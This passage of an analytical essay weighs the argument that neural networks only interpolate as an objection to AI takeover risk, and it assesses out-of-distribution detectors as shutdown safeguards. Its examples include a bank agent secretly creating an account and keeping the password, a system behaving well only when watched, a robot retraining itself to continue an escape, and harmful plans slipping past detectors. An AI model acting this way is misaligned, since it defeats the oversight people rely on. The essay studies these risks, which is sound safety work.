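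This is probably the best remaining argument for the second premise, but thin training coverage would protect against some stages of a takeover much better than others. An agent might get its first real opportunity during ordinary work. Suppose a bank employs one to run its computer systems for a year. The developer will have trained it thoroughly on such systems, because that is what the bank is paying for. Thin coverage might make the agent clumsy once the authorities tried to shut it down, but it would offer much less protection at the start, when the agent would only need to create an extra account for itself and keep the password.

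## A claim about capability or a claim about alignment

An AI agent working for a bank might leave the bank's accounts alone because it lacks the skill to take them over, or because it doesn't aim to. The interpolation objection is only about skill. Even if networks are helpless in unfamiliar situations, their goals could still be bad.

### The conditional

The risk argument includes the claim that if AI systems become able to act effectively in new situations, what they aim at in those situations matters a great deal. People who make the interpolation objection can fully accept this claim, but they expect systems to lack that ability.

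The same point can be made with probabilities. The chance of catastrophe from a system's own goals is roughly

P(able) × P(harmful aims, given able) × P(catastrophe, given both)

Suppose a critic puts the chance of capable systems within ten years at 10% and accepts 30% and 50% for the other two factors. Multiplying the three gives 1.5%. If the same critic thinks capable systems are 80% likely within 30 years, the result for that period is 12%, even though the critic's view of alignment hasn't changed.

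Other objections concern the second factor. Pope expects systems to come to want what their training rewards. In *Against Doom and Pause AI*, segyges quotes Millidge's view that solving alignment for current agents based on language models is "actually fairly straightforward". Liron said in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, an early 2026 episode of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he had found the programming agent Claude Code extremely capable, yet it did what he asked and then waited for the next instruction. He took this as slight evidence that obedient agents are easier to build than he had thought. All three views could be right even if networks generalized very well.

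One way to tell which kind of objection a critic holds is to ask whether they would worry about a network that did handle unfamiliar situations well. If they wouldn't, they need an argument about alignment. A critic can hold both kinds of objection, but evidence for one tends to weaken the other. Any demonstration that good conduct carries over to a new kind of situation also shows that something a network learned can carry over.

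### A limit on particular methods

The objection offers reassurance only about systems that have the limit, for as long as they have it. Byrnes (2023) makes this argument in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, although he is an LLM plateau-ist himself, which he defines as someone who thinks large language models (LLMs) will stop improving before they become AI that would radically change the world. He answers "No no no, a million times no" to the question of whether such a plateau would make worries about extinction wrong. The case for danger is older than language models, and he expects people to build something more capable eventually.

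Byrnes gives two examples of writers who missed this. Venkatesh Rao argued that a language model trained on internet data wouldn't be a powerful agent, though an AI with a robot body could be. Byrnes replies that, if so, people will obviously build the AI with a robot body. Sarah Constantin titled an essay "Why I am not an AI doomer" but agreed that AGI would kill everyone by default. She disputed only that AGI would arrive soon and through larger language models.

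In June 2026 Byrnes added that he regretted the word "plateau". He now says that language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that matter more. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish keeps getting much better at chess, and nobody expects it to take over the world. Rising benchmark scores alone can't refute this version of his claim. It is also hard to test, because Byrnes withholds most of his reasons for fear of helping somebody build dangerous AI sooner.

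Byrnes told Liron that language models struggle most in territory that no human has explored and no training data cover. Liron replied that this weakness no longer offers much protection if ordinary programming counts as familiar, since a system might be able to destroy the world without doing anything novel. Byrnes thought language models would be unable to wipe out humans and run the world by themselves, but he encouraged others to prepare for the possibility. When Liron pressed him for a probability of doom, he said 90%, mainly because he expects a different kind of AI.

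That successor could also be harder to align. In the comments under *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes wrote that more reinforcement learning generally makes AI less safe. In his view, language models get most of their ability from imitating people, while a more brainlike system would get it from reinforcement learning and planning. If he is right, the successor may lack the friendliness that impressed Liron. This is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, so the evidence for it is indirect.

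Chollet is trying to overcome the limit he describes. He and Mike Knoop founded Ndea, a laboratory that aims to build AGI by merging deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs (Y Combinator, *Ndea*). For the puzzle with falling coloured cells, such a system would look for a short program that turns every example's first grid into its second. With 100 basic operations, there are ten billion possible five-step programs, so a neural network could be used to choose which to try first. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) presented this combination as a way past the limits of deep learning.

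There may be several other ways past them. *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* mentions further training on the problem at hand and searching through a model's internal representations, as well as the search over chains of thought that Chollet attributed to o3. Yann LeCun, another prominent critic of language models, favours systems that learn a model of the world. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, he and his co-authors want AI that can learn to outperform humans at any important task humans do.

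Journalists sometimes treat this kind of scepticism as an answer to fears about AI. For example, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* contrasts Chollet's belief that language models won't lead to AGI with technology executives' warnings about a threat to humanity. It quotes Chollet as saying that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet was complaining about this delay, though somebody afraid of AGI might welcome it.

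How long the limit might last is mostly guesswork. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In a common version, if the last breakthrough of a given size came t years ago, the chance of another within s years is s/(t + s), which is 25% when s is a third of t. Transformers date from 2017, nine years before the essay, so the chance of something equally important within three years is 25%. The essay dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of something that important within about five years.

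Each estimate is based on a single interval, and the next breakthrough might not provide the missing ability. But the calculation shows that "this is far away" doesn't follow from "this needs a new method" and needs its own argument.

### What the limit would do to safety training

If networks work only near their training data, that limit applies to good conduct as well as to skill. A model learns to refuse dangerous requests and accept correction through training, just as it learns to program, so if nothing it learns carries over to unfamiliar situations, these habits won't either.

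A defender of the objection can answer that a model without skills doesn't need restraint. This works only if the model lacks skills wherever it lacks restraint, and safety training usually covers far fewer situations than pretraining. On the interpolation view, there should therefore be many situations where a model has the skills to do harm but no trained restraint. Suppose pretraining taught a model to make bank transfers in 50 languages, and safety training taught it to refuse fraudulent ones in five of them. If the refusals don't carry over to other languages, the model will help with fraud in the remaining 45.

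A real model might well refuse in many of those languages. The defender could say this is because the languages are close together in the model's internal representation, so a refusal learned in one applies in another. But then the model's skills could spread in the same way, and the defender would need a reason to expect that they wouldn't spread to anything dangerous.

A commenter on *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* raises a related problem without assuming that networks only interpolate. Any model relies on many abstractions that may fail outside its training data, and the ones behind its good behavior may fail before the ones behind its important skills.

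### Stopping when the input is unfamiliar

The objection suggests a safeguard. If a system is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, developers can make it stop or hand control to a person whenever it receives one. This would prevent some accidents caused by incompetence. It could also stop a capable system whose goal had misgeneralized, if the software detected the unfamiliar input in time.

A detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In the compression test that a commenter proposed on *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*, the score is the error an autoencoder makes when it reconstructs the input. Suppose the training inputs are pairs of equal numbers between 0 and 10, such as (3, 3). A simple autoencoder can store each pair as one number and reconstruct it exactly. It turns (3, −3) into (0, 0),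 an error of about 4.2, so the detector raises an alarm. But the autoencoder reconstructs (1,000, 1,000) perfectly, so the detector raises no alarm even though that pair is far from the training data.

In this case the developer could also check whether the stored number is in the usual range. That check wouldn't catch an input that the autoencoder compresses to a familiar point with the wrong meaning. For example, a factory robot's autoencoder might store a person crouching on the floor as a crate, with a small reconstruction error.

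Detectors that use a classifier's uncertainty or internal features have similar problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that these detectors confuse unfamiliarity with high uncertainty or with distance between features. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may be uncertain about a blurred dog, which is a familiar kind of input, and confident that a fox is a dog. The fox's features may also be close to those of ordinary dogs, because the network didn't need to learn what separates dogs from foxes. The paper finds that larger models don't solve the problem and that generative models, which learn the distribution of the inputs themselves, also have limits.

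A system that behaves well only under supervision poses a harder version of this problem. Something in its internal activity must differ when nobody is watching, but the difference might be tiny compared with the ordinary variation between tasks. A detector based on overall distance could therefore miss it.

Another proposal in the same discussion is to have the system predict its next sensor readings and shut it down if its accumulated errors grow much larger than they were in simulation. Developers could then add the cases that caused the errors to its training. The commenter adds that people should have to approve each addition, because otherwise a robot that shut down outside the factory could train on the outdoors, restart and continue its escape. However, the method could miss an agent whose harmful plan is going as it predicted, since that agent may not make large errors.

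For language models, unfamiliar text is easiest to detect when the model has a narrow job. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning on the familiar kind of text can improve detection. It also describes a method that compares a text's probability under the fine-tuned model with its probability under the original. Suppose a long banking query has a probability of 10^−30 under a model fine-tuned for a bank and 10^−40 under the original, while a short question about cooking has probabilities of 10^−25 and 10^−20. The fine-tuned model alone would make the cooking question look more familiar, partly because it is short. But the ratio of the fine-tuned probability to the original is 10^10 for the banking query and 10^−5 for the cooking question, which correctly identifies the banking query as the familiar one. A general-purpose agent has no narrow job,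 so it is much less clear what its detector should count as unfamiliar.

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use similar methods to catch false statements. A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, so they treat it as a classifier and adapt detectors designed for classifiers. Their detectors need no extra training and use only one sample of the model's output. They report strong accuracy on reasoning tasks, where earlier detectors did less well. This is useful progress on reliability, but an agent can pursue the wrong goal without getting any facts wrong.

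Even an accurate detector could be hard to use. Suppose one step in 10,000 is dangerous, and the detector catches 90% of dangerous steps but also stops 1% of ordinary ones. Over 10,000 steps, it will raise about 100 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones. Because about 99% of the alarms are false, a company using the detector will be tempted to raise the threshold or switch it off.

### Setting priorities

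Someone who grants all this can still say that the objection should change what people do now. If current systems can't pursue goals of their own in unfamiliar situations, money spent on preventing them from taking over might do more good preventing misuse or accidents. Researchers could return to misaligned goals once somebody found a way past the limit, and study real examples instead of guessing what those systems would be like.

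Byrnes's own choices support part of this reply. He works on aligning brainlike AI because he doesn't expect language models to be the main danger, and his view of their limits affects his policy advice. In 2023 he argued that a pause on giant training runs would probably be counterproductive if dangerous AI required a different approach. He thought a pause would push researchers towards better algorithms, with which a system of GPT-4's size or much smaller could be dangerous. He preferred to persuade researchers not to publish ideas that might lead to such a system. One commenter on *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* replied that better language models would speed up all research, including the search for their successor, so a pause might help after all. Byrnes classed language models with ordinary programming tools. That comparison looks weaker now that agents do much of the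 programming. By early 2026 Liron, a software engineer, hardly looked at his own code any more.

How far to shift priorities depends on how sure anyone can be about the limit. Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), recommends wide margins of error because language models might keep improving or might run into an unexpected obstacle. Somebody pointed out to Byrnes that AI winters, periods of stalled progress, had lasted as long as 30 years and that nothing guaranteed there wouldn't be another. Byrnes agreed but said that a guarantee was the wrong threshold. People have reason to prepare for a serious danger well before they can be certain it will arrive.

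Postponing alignment research until a new method overcomes the limit would also be risky if it left little time to respond. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT, and Astral Codex Ten attributes most of that delay to scaling up. Developers now have the computing power, so they could apply a new method much faster. The objector's reply is therefore a better reason to move some effort to nearer problems than to postpone alignment research.
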